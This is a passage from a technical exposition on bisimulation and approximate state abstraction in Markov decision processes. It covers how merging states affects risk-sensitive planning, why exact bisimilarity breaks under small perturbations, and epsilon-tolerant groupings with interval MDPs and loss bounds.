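The copied policy needs memory, random numbers and the exact transition probabilities, so it is more useful for proofs than for controlling a robot. But its existence shows that the same return distributions are achievable from both s and t. The best achievable CVaR and the lowest achievable chance of a crash are therefore the same from both states.

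A planner can search the quotient MDP for low-risk policies without missing anything, provided it allows policies with memory and randomness. This follows from running the construction on the quotient, with an imagined run in the full MDP. Rosas traces the name "bisimulation" to this ability of two MDPs to simulate each other, so that an agent can do in either one whatever it can do in the other.

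### Coarser groupings

Planners who care only about the mean return can merge more states than bisimulation allows. In 2006, Lihong Li, Thomas Walsh and Michael Littman arranged existing state abstractions into a hierarchy of five types. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* (Walsh, Li and Littman, 2006) summarises what each type guarantees for planning and for Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience.

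| Type | What the states in a group share | Planning on the groups | Q-learning on the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-irrelevance (bisimulation) | Rewards and group-to-group probabilities | Optimal | Converges to an optimal policy |
| Qπ-irrelevance | The value of each action under every policy | Optimal | Converges to an optimal policy |
| Q*-irrelevance | The optimal value of each action | Optimal | Converges to an optimal policy |
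| a*-irrelevance | An optimal action and its value | Optimal | May not converge, but the best-looking actions are optimal |
| π*-irrelevance | An optimal action | Can fail | Can converge to a worse policy |

*Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls bisimulation the strictest type in this hierarchy. That is true only if "every policy" in the second row means every policy defined on the groups. Otherwise the policy that gets stuck in state 5 would separate states 1 and 2, even though they are bisimilar.

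Terminology also varies. Zhang, Lipton and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments*, equate model-irrelevance with bisimulation, whereas *On the relation of bisimulation, model irrelevance, and corresponding regret bounds* describes model-irrelevance as stricter. The two concepts are the same when both compare the probabilities of entering groups, as in the table.

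The last type, π*-irrelevance, can lead a planner to choose the wrong action. Suppose state x earns 1 per step forever and state y earns 0 forever, whatever the agent does. Every action is optimal in both, so π*-irrelevance allows a planner to merge them. With equal weights, the merged state earns 0.5 per step and is worth 5. Now suppose an agent in another state must choose between moving to x, which is actually worth 10, and moving to a state z worth 6. The planner compares 5 with 6 and wrongly chooses z.

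The coarser types can save a lot of space. Walsh and colleagues describe a small grid world whose states also record a colour and a counter, each with d possible values. An agent can raise the colour for a penalty that depends on the current colour, or raise the counter for a fixed penalty. Bisimulation can drop the counter, which affects neither rewards nor anything else, but it has to keep the colour because it must match the rewards of every action. Q*-irrelevance also drops the counter and keeps the colour, because the colour affects the value of a poor action. An abstraction of type a* keeps only the agent's position, so its size does not grow with d.

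### A sure reward and a gamble

All four coarser types compare means or optimal actions, not risk. Suppose all actions have the same effect and the discount factor is 0.9. State c always moves to a state with reward 1, while state g moves with equal probability to a state with reward 0 or one with reward 2. All later rewards are 0.

| Measure of the return | From c | From g |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.9 | 0.9 |
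| Variance | 0 | 0.81 |
| CVaR at level 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Worst case | 0.9 | 0 |

Every action has the same value in c as in g under any policy, so all four coarser types of abstraction allow a planner to merge the two states. Bisimulation keeps them apart because states with rewards 0, 1 and 2 must be in different classes, and c and g enter those classes with different probabilities.

Merging c and g with equal weights produces a state whose return is 0 a quarter of the time, 0.9 half the time and 1.8 a quarter of the time. Its CVaR at level 0.5 is 0.45, which is wrong for both. A cautious planner choosing between moving to c and moving to g can no longer distinguish them.

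Kastner and colleagues proved that this problem is general. They studied models that give the correct value for every policy, which is enough for maximising the mean. In one example, always taking action b gives a return spread evenly between −2 and 2, but the model replaces it with a certain return of 0. A planner that penalises variance should avoid b, but it can't detect this from the model, where b's return has no variance. They proved that planning in such models can always give the right answer only for risk measures that are increasing functions of the mean. The possible loss also grows as the planner becomes more averse to risk.

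Matching the return distribution for every policy is sufficient for any risk measure. Because a whole distribution is hard to learn, a more practical version matches only selected statistics and so supports only some risk measures. An exact bisimulation preserves the whole distribution automatically, if the planner knows the model well enough to find one.

### How strongly one action beats another

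Coarse groupings can also hide how close a decision was. Tanwisuth and Leja (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Policy-Preserving Abstractions with Abstention for One-Shot Decisions*, argue that abstractions that preserve only optimal policies discard information about confidence. They propose recording the decision margin, which is how much better the best action is than the alternatives, and having the system abstain when the margin is small.

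Suppose two states have the same best action, worth 5 in both, but the next best action is worth 4.99 in one state and 1 in the other. Both a* and π* abstractions can merge these states. A system that hands over to a person whenever the gap between the best and next best actions is below 0.1 should hand over in the first state and act in the second, but after merging it has to treat them alike.

The objection applies to a* and π* abstractions but not to bisimulation, which preserves Q* for every action and therefore every margin. Q*-irrelevance also preserves margins, so a designer who wants only margins doesn't need the full strictness of bisimulation. Tanwisuth and Leja's work is a position paper that leaves open how to learn the margins and how to set the threshold when people disagree about how serious a mistake would be. A margin computed from a badly estimated model may be wrong, and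 an exact match within that model would copy the error from one state to another.

### Rewards that match only on average

The proofs about risk assume that the state and action determine the reward. If the reward is random, R(s, a) usually stands for its mean, and Zhang, Lipton and colleagues define bisimulation in terms of expected rewards. For example, an action might give a reward of 1 in one state, give 0 or 2 with equal probability in another, and end the run in both. Both rewards have a mean of 1, so the states are bisimilar under this definition and have the same value, even though their risks differ. This repeats the earlier comparison of a sure reward with a gamble, but the randomness is now in the reward rather than the transitions, so bisimulation can't detect it.

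Castro and colleagues require the whole distribution of rewards to match for this reason. Even that is not enough when the reward and the next state are correlated. Suppose an action gives a reward of 0 or 2 with equal probability, then leads to a state worth a further 0 or 2 after discounting, also with equal probability. The total is 0 or 4 if high rewards come with good next states, but always 2 if they come with bad ones. Both cases have the same reward distribution and transition probabilities, but their returns differ. The definition therefore has to compare the joint distribution of the reward and the next state's class.

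A modeller can avoid both problems by making the random reward part of the state. The randomness is then in the transitions, which bisimulation does compare. Godbout and Durand (2025) note in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* that this kind of conversion works whenever the reward has a discrete distribution.

### Hazards that the model omits

Such conversions don't help if the model leaves out the danger. Zhang, Lipton and colleagues give the example of a dishwashing robot, for which a bisimulation can ignore the kitchen wallpaper. If one kind of wallpaper catches fire easily and the model has no reward or label for fire, a dangerous kitchen and a safe one can be bisimilar, like the crashed and idle robots earlier.

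### Risk-averse plans may need a memory

Bisimulation preserves the best achievable CVaR, but a policy that depends only on the current class may not achieve it. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) explain in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that maximising CVaR sometimes requires memory, although maximising the mean never does.

For example, suppose an agent first receives a reward of 0 or 10 with equal probability. Either way, it then reaches the same state and chooses between a certain reward of 1 and a gamble that gives 0 or 4 with equal probability. Rewards are not discounted, and the agent aims to maximise CVaR at level 0.75, the average of the worst three-quarters of outcomes.

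Those outcomes include every run that began with 0, so after a 0 the agent should gamble to maximise the mean. They also include the worse half of the runs that began with 10, so after a 10 the agent should take the sure 1. This policy gives a CVaR of (0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 11) / 0.75 = 5. Always gambling gives about 4.67, and always taking the sure 1 gives about 4.33. Choosing at random without looking at the first reward does no better than always gambling.

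Instead of adding the rewards so far to the state, one popular shortcut adds the current risk level, a number between 0 and 1. Hau and colleagues found an MDP in which the standard algorithm of this kind fails to find the best policy, however finely it divides the risk levels. Godbout and Durand then showed that in some MDPs no single policy based on the state and current risk level is optimal for every starting level. They recommend training separate policies for particular levels.

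Adding the total reward so far to the state works, as Hau and colleagues confirm, but it can make the state space very large. With discounting, the state also has to include the step number. Bisimilar states s and t remain bisimilar when the same total and step number are added to both, because each action then adds the same reward to both totals. A planner can therefore shrink the MDP first and then add the total to the smaller model.

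## Why small changes to a model destroy bisimilarity

Merging bisimilar states preserves a great deal, but a planner must first find states that match exactly. Changing a single probability by 0.001 can make two bisimilar states no longer bisimilar, and can do the same to many other pairs whose own probabilities and rewards have not changed. Researchers raised this objection almost as soon as bisimulation was extended to probabilistic systems.

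### The objection, 1990 to 2004

Larsen and Skou published their definition in 1989. A year later, Alessandro Giacalone, Chi-Chang Jou and Scott Smolka proposed measuring how similarly two states behave, instead of only checking whether they are equivalent. *Robust Probabilistic Bisimilarity for Labelled Markov Chains* (Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues, 2025) explains that the three proposed this because exact equivalences are sensitive to small changes in the probabilities. *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (Spork, Baier and colleagues, 2024) notes that even an infinitesimal change can make two bisimilar states non-bisimilar, which in practice makes the quotient larger.

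In planning, Dean and colleagues introduced a tolerance in 1997 for a different reason. They wanted to shrink minimal models that were too large even when every number in them was correct. Ferns and colleagues later described that work as a response to the sensitivity problem, which it also helps with. The two problems differ because a planner with a correct model can choose between the exact quotient and a smaller approximate one. When the numbers are estimated, the exact quotient may be no smaller than the original model, so the planner may need an approximate one to get any reduction.

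In 2004, Ferns and colleagues called bisimulation "too stringent". Their main complaint was its sensitivity to small changes in the model. They argued that if p and q differ only slightly in the four-state example, we should expect s and t to be "practically bisimilar". The two states have nearly the same value, so merging them would arguably be safe in the older sense of not spoiling the solution, but bisimulation cannot express near-equivalence.

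### A change of 0.001

In the four-state example, s and t give no reward and then lead to u, which has value 0, or to v, which has value 10. Suppose both lead to u with probability 0.5, and then q, the probability that t leads to u, rises to 0.501.

| | q = 0.5 | q = 0.501 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of s | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Value of t | 4.5 | 4.491 |
| Chance of ending in u from t | 0.5 | 0.501 |
| CVaR at level 0.6 from t | 1.5 | 1.485 |
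| Classes | {s, t}, {u}, {v} | {s}, {t}, {u}, {v} |

The value, the chance of ending in u and the CVaR all change by 1% or less, but the class {s, t} splits into {s} and {t}. A planner that still merged s and t with equal weights would give both a value of 4.4955, which is off by 0.0045 for each.

The values of s and t differ by 9 times the difference between p and q. This gap shrinks steadily as q approaches 0.5, but the classes don't change until q is exactly 0.5.

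A small change in reward can increase the number of classes even more. Let p = 0.5 and q = 0.6. If v earns 0, all four states form one class. Raising that reward to 0.001 changes the values of u, v, s and t to 0, 0.01, 0.0045 and 0.0036, which puts each state in its own class.

### Why almost every change breaks a match

Bisimilarity requires the numbers in a model to satisfy a set of equations. In the four-state example, we can draw each model as a point (p, q) in a square. States s and t are bisimilar only on the diagonal, where p = q. If we start on the diagonal and change p and q by small independent random amounts drawn from a continuous distribution, the new point lies off the diagonal with probability 1.

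Larger models work the same way in more dimensions. For a pair of states, the definition requires one reward equation for each action and one transition probability equation for each action and class. The eight-state example has two actions and five classes, which gives 12 equations per pair, two of them redundant because probabilities add up to 1. Any equation that the numbers could violate confines the model to a lower-dimensional surface with zero volume. A finite set of states has only finitely many groupings, so all these surfaces together still have zero volume. So when the numbers vary independently, almost every perturbation breaks every match that depends on such an equation.

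Rounding error in computer arithmetic can be enough to make an exact test separate two bisimilar states. Suppose one state moves to two successors in a class, with probabilities 0.1 and 0.2, and another moves to a single successor in that class with probability 0.3. The total probabilities are equal, but in standard double precision 0.1 + 0.2 comes to 0.30000000000000004, so an exact comparison treats them as different.

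### Matches that survive

Some equations hold regardless of the exact transition probabilities. If all successors of s and t belong to one class, both states enter that class with probability 1, however they divide the probability among its members.

A labelled Markov chain has no actions or rewards, but its states carry labels such as "failed". In *Perturbation equivalence in labelled Markov chains*, Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues (2026) considered changes to the transition probabilities that keep the labels and the set of possible transitions fixed. They proved that two different states remain bisimilar under all such changes exactly when they have the same label and every successor of one remains bisimilar to every successor of the other under all such changes.

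This can happen in two ways. Either runs from the two states always produce the same labels until they meet in the same state at the same time, after which they have the same future, or every run from either state produces the same endless sequence of labels. In the eight-state example, if we treat the rewards as fixed labels, states 7 and 8 meet the second condition because both earn 1 forever. States 4 and 5 meet neither condition, and raising the probability that action a takes state 4 to state 7 from 0.8 to 0.801 makes them no longer bisimilar.

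Fatmi and colleagues proved that, for any ε above zero, two states that stay bisimilar under all changes of at most ε also stay bisimilar under changes of any size. Suppose s and t are bisimilar, s can move to x or y, and some sequence of labels is more likely from x than from y by an amount d. The key step of the proof shifts a probability δ from s's transition to y onto its transition to x. This makes the corresponding sequence more likely from s by δd and leaves its probability from t unchanged. However small δ is, δd is above zero, so s and t are no longer bisimilar.

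Two states can also remain bisimilar if the perturbation respects a symmetry. In the dice game craps, a player whose first roll is 4, 5, 6, 8, 9 or 10 keeps rolling two dice until they either roll that total again and win or roll a 7 and lose. D'Innocenzo, Abate and Katoen (2012), in *Robust PCTL Model Checking*, model the game with nine states, which form six bisimulation classes. The states for 4 and 10 are bisimilar because fair dice roll both totals with probability 1/12. The states for 5 and 9 are bisimilar for the same reason, as are those for 6 and 8. D'Innocenzo and colleagues point out that small perturbations or numerical approximations would invalidate these equivalences. For example, if one die lands on six slightly more often and on one slightly less often, 10 becomes more likely than 4.

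But suppose both dice land on one and six with probability 0.2 each, and on every other face with probability 0.15. The probabilities of rolling 4 and 10 both fall from 0.0833 to 0.0825. All three pairs remain bisimilar, as they do whenever opposite faces of each die are equally likely. Opposite faces add up to 7, so turning both dice upside down changes a total of 4 into a total of 10.

The third exception is a change to a number that several states share. In the hallway example, the robot's wheels might slip at each step. If the program uses a single slip probability for all 500 cells, changing it from 0.1 to 0.11 affects them all alike, and they still form 50 classes. If each cell has its own slip probability, small changes can make the 500 values differ, and there may be 500 classes. A modeller can't tell which case applies from a table of transition probabilities, because the table may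 be the same in both cases before the change.

### Estimates that almost never agree

Probabilities estimated for different states usually vary independently. Suppose s and t are identical, with p = q = 0.5, but the planner doesn't know this. It records 1,000 transitions from each state and estimates p and q by the fraction that went to u. The estimates agree only if the same number of transitions went to u from both states.

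We can calculate the chance of this exactly. The counts are equal when the number of moves from s to u plus the number of moves from t to v is exactly 1,000. Since all these moves have probability 0.5, this is the same as getting exactly 1,000 heads in 2,000 tosses of a fair coin. For n transitions from each state, the chance is

C(2n, n) / 4ⁿ ≈ 1/√(πn)

where C(2n, n) is the number of ways to choose n tosses out of 2n. With n = 1,000 this is about 1.8%.

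| Transitions from each state | Chance that the estimates are equal | Typical gap between them |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17.6% | 0.22 |
| 100 | 5.6% | 0.07 |
| 1,000 | 1.8% | 0.022 |
| 10,000 | 0.56% | 0.007 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.056% | 0.0007 |

The typical gap between the two estimates is the standard deviation of their difference. More data brings the estimates closer together but makes them less likely to be equal, because each can take more values. The exact quotient is therefore less likely to merge the two states, even though the model is more accurate.

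Most problems have more classes or actions than this one, which makes identical estimates even less likely. If each state could move to three classes with equal probability, 1,000 transitions from each state would give identical estimates with a probability of about 1 in 2,400. With two classes and four actions, and 1,000 transitions from each state for each action, all four pairs of estimates would have to match, and the probability of that is about 1 in 10 million.

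Kiefer and Tang (2021), in *Approximate Bisimulation Minimisation*, describe exact merging as "a safe approach" that may not be effective when the probabilities are imprecise. They note that a sampled version of a highly symmetric chain can have a much larger exact quotient than the original chain does. They therefore merge states that would match after a slight adjustment.

Pooling the 2,000 transitions from s and t to estimate one shared probability could avoid the problem. But this requires knowing in advance which states match, and the purpose of minimisation is to identify them.

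### One change, many splits

A split can spread to states whose own transitions have not changed. Suppose we add a chain of 100 states to the four-state example, in which s₁₀₀ always moves to s₉₉, s₉₉ to s₉₈, and so on down to s₁, which moves to s. We also add a second chain, t₁₀₀ to t₁, that leads to t in the same way. All 200 new states have reward 0.

When p = q, the states s₁ and t₁ are bisimilar because both always enter the class {s, t}. Then s₂ and t₂ are bisimilar because both always enter {s₁, t₁}, and the same reasoning applies all the way up the chains. The 204 states reduce to 103 classes.

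If q changes from 0.5 to 0.501, states s and t fall into separate classes. States s₁ and t₁ then transition to different classes, so they must separate too. The same reasoning separates s₂ from t₂, and so on up to s₁₀₀ and t₁₀₀. Changing one probability at the end splits 101 pairs, and the quotient has all 204 states.

Each step up the chains multiplies the difference in value by 0.9. The values of s₁₀₀ and t₁₀₀ therefore differ by only about 0.00000024, but bisimulation still separates them, just as it separates s and t.

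The split does not spread to two earlier states if they have the same probability of entering one side and the same probability of entering the other. For example, two states that each move to s with probability 0.5 and to t with probability 0.5 still match after s and t separate.

### Continuous states

Many control problems have continuous states, such as positions and speeds. Mozifian and colleagues consider exact partitioning generally impractical for these problems, because infinitesimal changes in the rewards or dynamics can alter the partition.

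In the extreme case, a small change leaves every class with a single point. Suppose a ball is at position x on a track from −1 to 1, its position halves at each step, and the reward is −x². Positions x and −x have equal rewards and move to x/2 and −x/2, which also have equal rewards, so each position is bisimilar to its mirror image. Now suppose a small measurement error adds 0.001x to the reward. Two different positions then have equal rewards only if they sum to 0.001. After one step they sum to 0.0005, so their next rewards differ. No two different positions are bisimilar any more, so the quotient is the same as the original problem.

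Exact grouping can still help if a continuous variable has no effect. If neither the rewards nor the ball's motion depends on the colour of the track, states that differ only in colour can share a class.

### Small changes with large effects

In all these examples, the split states still behave almost alike, so keeping them apart only makes the model larger than necessary. But a small change in a probability can have a large effect in the long run. Merging two states because their estimated numbers happen to match is then riskier for a planner than keeping them apart.

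Fatmi and colleagues' 2025 paper gives an example with coins that can be adapted to two machines. The first machine never fails, and the second fails with probability ε at each step. If ε = 0, their working states are bisimilar. For any positive ε, they are not, because the second machine will eventually fail with probability 1.

Suppose the true ε is 0.001. There is a 37% chance that 1,000 observed steps of the second machine include no failure. A planner that estimates ε from such a failure-free sample will set it to 0 and merge a machine that never fails with one that is certain to fail eventually. Discounting makes the mistake hard to notice, because with a discount factor of 0.9, the discounted probability of failure from the second machine's working state is only about 0.009.

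Small biases can also add up. In another of their examples, a player gains a point for tails and loses one for heads. With a fair coin, the score keeps reaching new highs and new lows forever, but if the probability of tails is 0.501, it eventually climbs towards infinity. The average gain is only 0.002 points per toss, so the expected score takes about 250,000 tosses to equal the typical random variation.

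To tell harmless merges from dangerous ones, Fatmi and colleagues run the process from both states side by side, using couplings to match successors. They call the states robustly bisimilar if some choice of couplings makes the two runs meet in the same state with probability 1. In the four-state example with p = q, both runs can move together to u or to v, so s and t are robustly bisimilar. Runs from the two machines' working states never meet, so those states are not robustly bisimilar. *On the Continuity of the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance* (Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues, 2026) proves that two states are robustly bisimilar exactly when they stay close, by a standard measure of distance, under every small enough perturbation.

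### Where exact reduction works

Exact reduction is most useful when people write the model themselves. For example, the designer of a protocol that tosses a fair coin writes 1/2 wherever the toss appears. These probabilities are exactly equal because the designer chose them, so they have no sampling error.

The model checkers PRISM and Storm both implement exact bisimulation. Kiefer and Tang point out that it helps more when a system has more symmetry, for instance when some variables have no effect on observable behaviour. Joost-Pieter Katoen and colleagues titled their 2007 study of the method "Bisimulation minimisation mostly speeds up probabilistic model checking", and Adnan Ahmed and colleagues titled their 2025 paper "Bisimulation minimisation still mostly speeds up probabilistic model checking".

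In their 2025 experiments, Fatmi and colleagues compared ordinary minimisation with a version that merges only robustly bisimilar states. These are some of the results on standard benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Original states | Exact quotient | Robust merges only |
|---|---|---|---|
| crowds (anonymous messaging) | 111,294 | 81 | 38,770 |
| brp (retransmission of lost data) | 5,192 | 16 | 2,765 |
| set isolation (randomised algorithm) | 8,196 | 19 | 27 |
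| egl (contract signing) | 115,710 | 131 | 131 |
| herman (self-stabilising network) | 32,768 | 612 | 612 |

Exact reduction makes all five models much smaller, but with some merges, a small error could cause a large difference in behaviour. The last three models have few or no such merges. In brp, about half of the states removed depend on them, and in crowds about a third. If the probabilities in crowds are exact, PRISM reduces the model to 81 states in 0.19 seconds. Otherwise, the checker may need 38,770 states, which took about 49 minutes to find.

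A stricter test keeps only the merges that remain exact under every change to the existing probabilities. In *Perturbation equivalence in labelled Markov chains*, Fatmi and colleagues found that this test gave the same reduced model as ordinary bisimilarity on 74 of 148 benchmark instances, so the reduction in those cases did not depend on the particular probabilities. In the herman models, which contain many random branches, the test merged far fewer states than bisimilarity did. Small changes can therefore break exact matches in these models, although the separated states still behave almost alike.

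In a hand-written model, whether an error destroys bisimilarity also depends on which numbers can vary independently. A network model might use the same message-loss probability throughout. If the modeller writes 0.02 and the true figure is 0.03, the answers will be wrong, but states that depend on that number in the same way will still be bisimilar. In a parametric Markov chain, where probabilities are formulas in named parameters, the modeller can check this directly. If two states have the same label and the same formula for the probability of entering each class, they are bisimilar for every permitted value of the parameters.

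## Allowing a fixed tolerance, 1997 to 2025

The simplest fix is to let states in the same group have slightly different rewards and transition probabilities. In the example with two chains of 100 states, changing one probability from 0.5 to 0.501 raised the number of groups from 103 to 204. A planner that ignores differences of up to 0.01 gets the 103 groups back. But states that match only roughly don't determine a single smaller model, and small differences can add up over many steps.

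### Blocks that agree to within epsilon

Dean and colleagues proposed this repair in 1997. They call a partition ε-homogeneous if any two states s and t in the same block satisfy two conditions for every action a:

- Rewards: |R(s, a) − R(t, a)| ≤ ε.
- Transitions: |P(B | s, a) − P(B | t, a)| ≤ ε for every block B.

With ε = 0, this is bisimulation. Their algorithm works like exact partition refinement. It starts with blocks of states whose rewards lie within ε of each other. It then splits any block whose states differ by more than ε in their probability of entering some block, making the largest pieces that stay within ε. The result never has more blocks than the exact minimal model, because bisimilar states have the same rewards and the same probabilities of entering each block, so no split separates them.

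In the four-state example with p = 0.5, q = 0.6 and ε = 0.1, states s and t enter {v} with probabilities 0.5 and 0.4. These differ by no more than ε, so s and t can share a block, and the partition is {s, t}, {u} and {v}.

### Intervals in place of numbers

The block {s, t} now has no single probability of moving to u. Averaging with equal weights gives 0.55, which is wrong for both states, and other weights give other values. Dean and colleagues keep the range instead, so the block moves to u with a probability between 0.5 and 0.6. They call such a model a bounded-parameter MDP, and many later researchers call it an interval MDP. It represents a family of ordinary MDPs, one for each way of choosing numbers from the ranges so that the probabilities add up to 1.

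Within the family, the pessimistic MDP has the lowest optimal value in every block at once, and the optimistic MDP has the highest. In the example, the pessimistic MDP moves from {s, t} to u with probability 0.6, which gives the block a value of 3.6, the true value of t. The optimistic MDP makes the same move with probability 0.5, which gives the block a value of 4.5, the true value of s.

An algorithm called interval value iteration finds both members. On each pass it ranks the blocks by their current estimated values, then uses that ranking to choose the worst or best probabilities the ranges allow. Suppose an action can lead to three blocks:

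| Value of block | Allowed probability | Pessimistic choice | Optimistic choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The lower ends add up to 0.7, which leaves 0.3 to assign. The pessimistic choice assigns as much of this as possible to the worst block and the rest to the next worst, for an average of 4. The optimistic choice starts with the best block instead, for an average of 6.

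The bounds apply to the original MDP, even though it usually isn't a member of the family. To see why, suppose that with n steps left, no state is worth less than the pessimistic value of its block. With n + 1 steps left, each state's true probabilities of entering the blocks lie within the ranges, so they can't give a lower average value than the pessimistic choice. The state's reward is also no lower than the bottom of its range. Every action is therefore worth at least as much as in the pessimistic model, so the lower bound also holds with n + 1 steps left. A symmetric argument gives the upper bound. A planner that follows the pessimistic model's best policy in the original MDP is guaranteed at least the lower bound.

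The bounds can be looser than necessary because the pessimistic model may combine a low reward from one state in a block with bad transition probabilities from another, even if no state in the block has both.

The experimental evidence from 1997 is thin. Dean and colleagues reported that a prototype made models substantially smaller, and that the reductions grew with ε, but they published no figures. They called their test problems "toy" problems and the results "of questionable value".

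### Why there is no single best grouping

Unlike equality, closeness is not transitive. If we add a state r to the example, with reward 0 and a probability of 0.7 of moving to u and otherwise to v, then with ε = 0.1, s can share a block with t, and t with r, but s and r can't share one because they differ by 0.2. The planner can choose {s, t} and {r}, or {s} and {t, r}. Neither partition allows further merging, so there is no unique coarsest partition. The earlier proof that every MDP has a largest bisimulation fails here because it relied on equality at each link in a chain of matching states.

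The choice of block for t can affect how other states are grouped. Suppose state y always moves to s and state z always moves to t, both with reward 0. If s and t share a block, y and z can share one too, which makes five blocks. If t joins r instead, y and z need separate blocks, which makes six. Dean and colleagues point out that either choice can be better, depending on later splits.

The order of splits also matters, because the tolerance applies to each block separately. Suppose ε = 0.1, and one state enters block B with probability 0.5 and another with probability 0.3. The difference is 0.2, so the two states must be separated. But if an earlier split had cut B into two halves, and the first state entered each half with probability 0.25 and the second with probability 0.15, both differences would be 0.1 and the states could stay together.

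As a result, the algorithm may find more blocks with a larger tolerance than with a smaller one. Trying every possible choice would find the smallest partition but is impractical. Dean and colleagues proved that deciding whether an ε-homogeneous partition of a given size exists is NP-complete.

Merging all states connected by a chain of close pairs would remove the ambiguity, but it can group states that behave very differently. In an example from Spork and colleagues, states are numbered from 0 to 100, and state i moves to a goal with probability i/100. Neighbours differ by only 0.01, so a chain connects state 0, which never moves to the goal, to state 100, which always does.

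### How much value a tolerance can cost

A planner can also average the numbers in each group, solve the resulting MDP and use its policy in the original. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2016), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, bounded the loss from doing this. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, and π is the policy found by planning on the groups, then in every state s

V*(s) − V^π(s) ≤ 2ε(1 + γ(|S| − 1)) / (1 − γ)³

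A direct argument gives a smaller bound. Let N be the number of groups. Replacing the averaged numbers with those of a real state changes the reward by at most ε. It changes the probability of each group by at most ε, and since these changes cancel out, at most Nε/2 of the probability moves from some groups to others. Values range from 0 to 1/(1 − γ), so the error from one step is at most

δ = ε + γNε / (2(1 − γ))

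If this error recurs at every step, the discounted total is at most δ/(1 − γ). The averaged model can underrate the best policy by that much and overrate its own policy by the same amount, so the loss is at most

2δ/(1 − γ) = 2ε/(1 − γ) + γNε/(1 − γ)²

The factor N appears because the tolerance applies to each group separately. Chen and Jiang instead define approximate bisimulation with a limit on the total difference across all groups. If that total is at most ε, the last term shrinks to γε/(1 − γ)².

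The table shows the three bounds for 100 states in 20 groups, with ε = 0.001.

| Discount factor | Highest possible value | Bound of Abel and colleagues | Direct bound | Direct bound, tolerance on the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.81 | 0.044 | 0.006 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 180 | 1.8 | 0.11 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 1,521 | 7.6 | 0.42 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 198,020 | 198 | 10.1 |

No policy can lose more than the highest possible value, so a bound above that value is useless. With 100 states and a discount factor of 0.95, the 2016 bound falls below that value only when ε is less than about 0.000013.

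These are worst cases, and the actual loss may be much smaller. Chen and Jiang note, for instance, that errors in rewards and transitions can cancel. But the growth as γ approaches 1 doesn't come only from loose proofs. Suppose both machines from the earlier example, one reliable and one that fails with probability 0.001 at each step, earn 1 per step while they work and nothing after a failure.

| Discount factor | Value of reliable machine | Value of faulty machine |
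|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 9.9 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 91 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 500 |

A tolerance of 0.001 lets a planner merge the working states of the two machines. With equal weights and a discount factor of 0.999, the merged machine is worth about 667. A planner choosing between the faulty machine and an alternative worth 600 would take the machine and lose about 100. An interval MDP instead gives the merged machine a value between 500 and 1,000, so a planner that goes by the lower bound takes the alternative.

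In a longer version of their paper from 2017, Abel and colleagues tested approximate grouping on five small problems with a discount factor of 0.95. They grouped states with similar optimal action values rather than similar rewards and transitions, so the tests are only indirect evidence about ε-homogeneity. In a problem with 100 states and random transitions, no two states matched exactly, and the number of groups and the value of the resulting policy both fell smoothly as the tolerance grew. In a problem where a taxi has to deliver passengers, tolerances between 0.02 and 0.025 reduced the number of states without lowering the policy's value. Larger tolerances lowered it because the groups no longer held the information needed to complete the task. The results show how much merging is possible but don't measure how much computation it saves, because Abel and colleagues solved each problem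 before grouping its states.

### Regret bounds and a disagreement about names

*On the relation of bisimulation, model irrelevance, and corresponding regret bounds*, a 2025 workshop paper from the machine learning conference NeurIPS, also studies this loss, which it calls regret. It compares a "naive" and a "smart" way of turning a policy for the groups back into a policy for the original states, and proves a strictly better guarantee for the smart one. The smart method also performed significantly better on randomly generated test problems called Garnet MDPs.

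The paper attributes part of the difference to the action gap, another name for the decision margin. If every estimated action value is within 0.1 of the truth, a planner still picks the best action whenever the gap is more than 0.2. Errors therefore matter most in states where the gap is small.

The 2025 paper describes its bounds as the first for approximate bisimulation, although Abel and colleagues had bounded the same kind of loss nine years earlier for groups of states with similar rewards and transitions. The claim makes sense only if bisimulation differs from model irrelevance, the strictest type of abstraction in Li, Walsh and Littman's hierarchy. The paper treats model irrelevance as stricter, but Zhang, Lipton and colleagues equate the two, and Chen and Jiang use both names for a single definition.

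The 2025 claim would fit a reading in which model irrelevance compares the probabilities of reaching individual states. That rule would separate states 1 and 2 in the eight-state example, whereas bisimulation merges them.

### Would a small change make the states match?

Verification researchers have proposed many other tolerances. Spork and colleagues compared them for labelled Markov chains. All the relations below require related states to have the same label.

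| Relation | What else it requires | Tolerances add up | Divides states into groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε-bisimulation | Some coupling puts probability at least 1 − ε on related successors | Yes | No |
| ε-APB (approximate probabilistic bisimulation) | Probabilities of entering any closed set differ by at most ε | Yes | No |
| Up-to-(n, ε) bisimulation | A match within ε for n steps | Yes | No |
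| Weak ε-bisimulation | A match within ε, ignoring steps that leave the label unchanged | Yes | No |
| Transitive ε-bisimulation | An ε-bisimulation that is also an equivalence relation | No | Yes |
| Branching ε-bisimulation | A match within ε, ignoring steps inside a group | No | Yes |
| ε-perturbed bisimulation | A change of at most ε to each state's transition probabilities makes the match exact | No | Yes |

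Some relations resemble distances in that their tolerances add up. If s matches t within 0.1 and t matches r within 0.1, then s matches r within 0.2. Relations that divide states into groups lack this property, but they are better suited to building smaller models.

Some of the definitions can relate states that behave very differently. In ε-APB, a closed set must contain every state related to any of its members. Suppose s always moves to state 0 in the chain of 101 states, and t always moves to state 100. Any closed set that contains state 0 or state 100 contains the whole chain, so ε-APB with a tolerance of 0.01 can relate s and t, although one never reaches the goal and the other always does. An ε-bisimulation does not relate them at any tolerance below 1.

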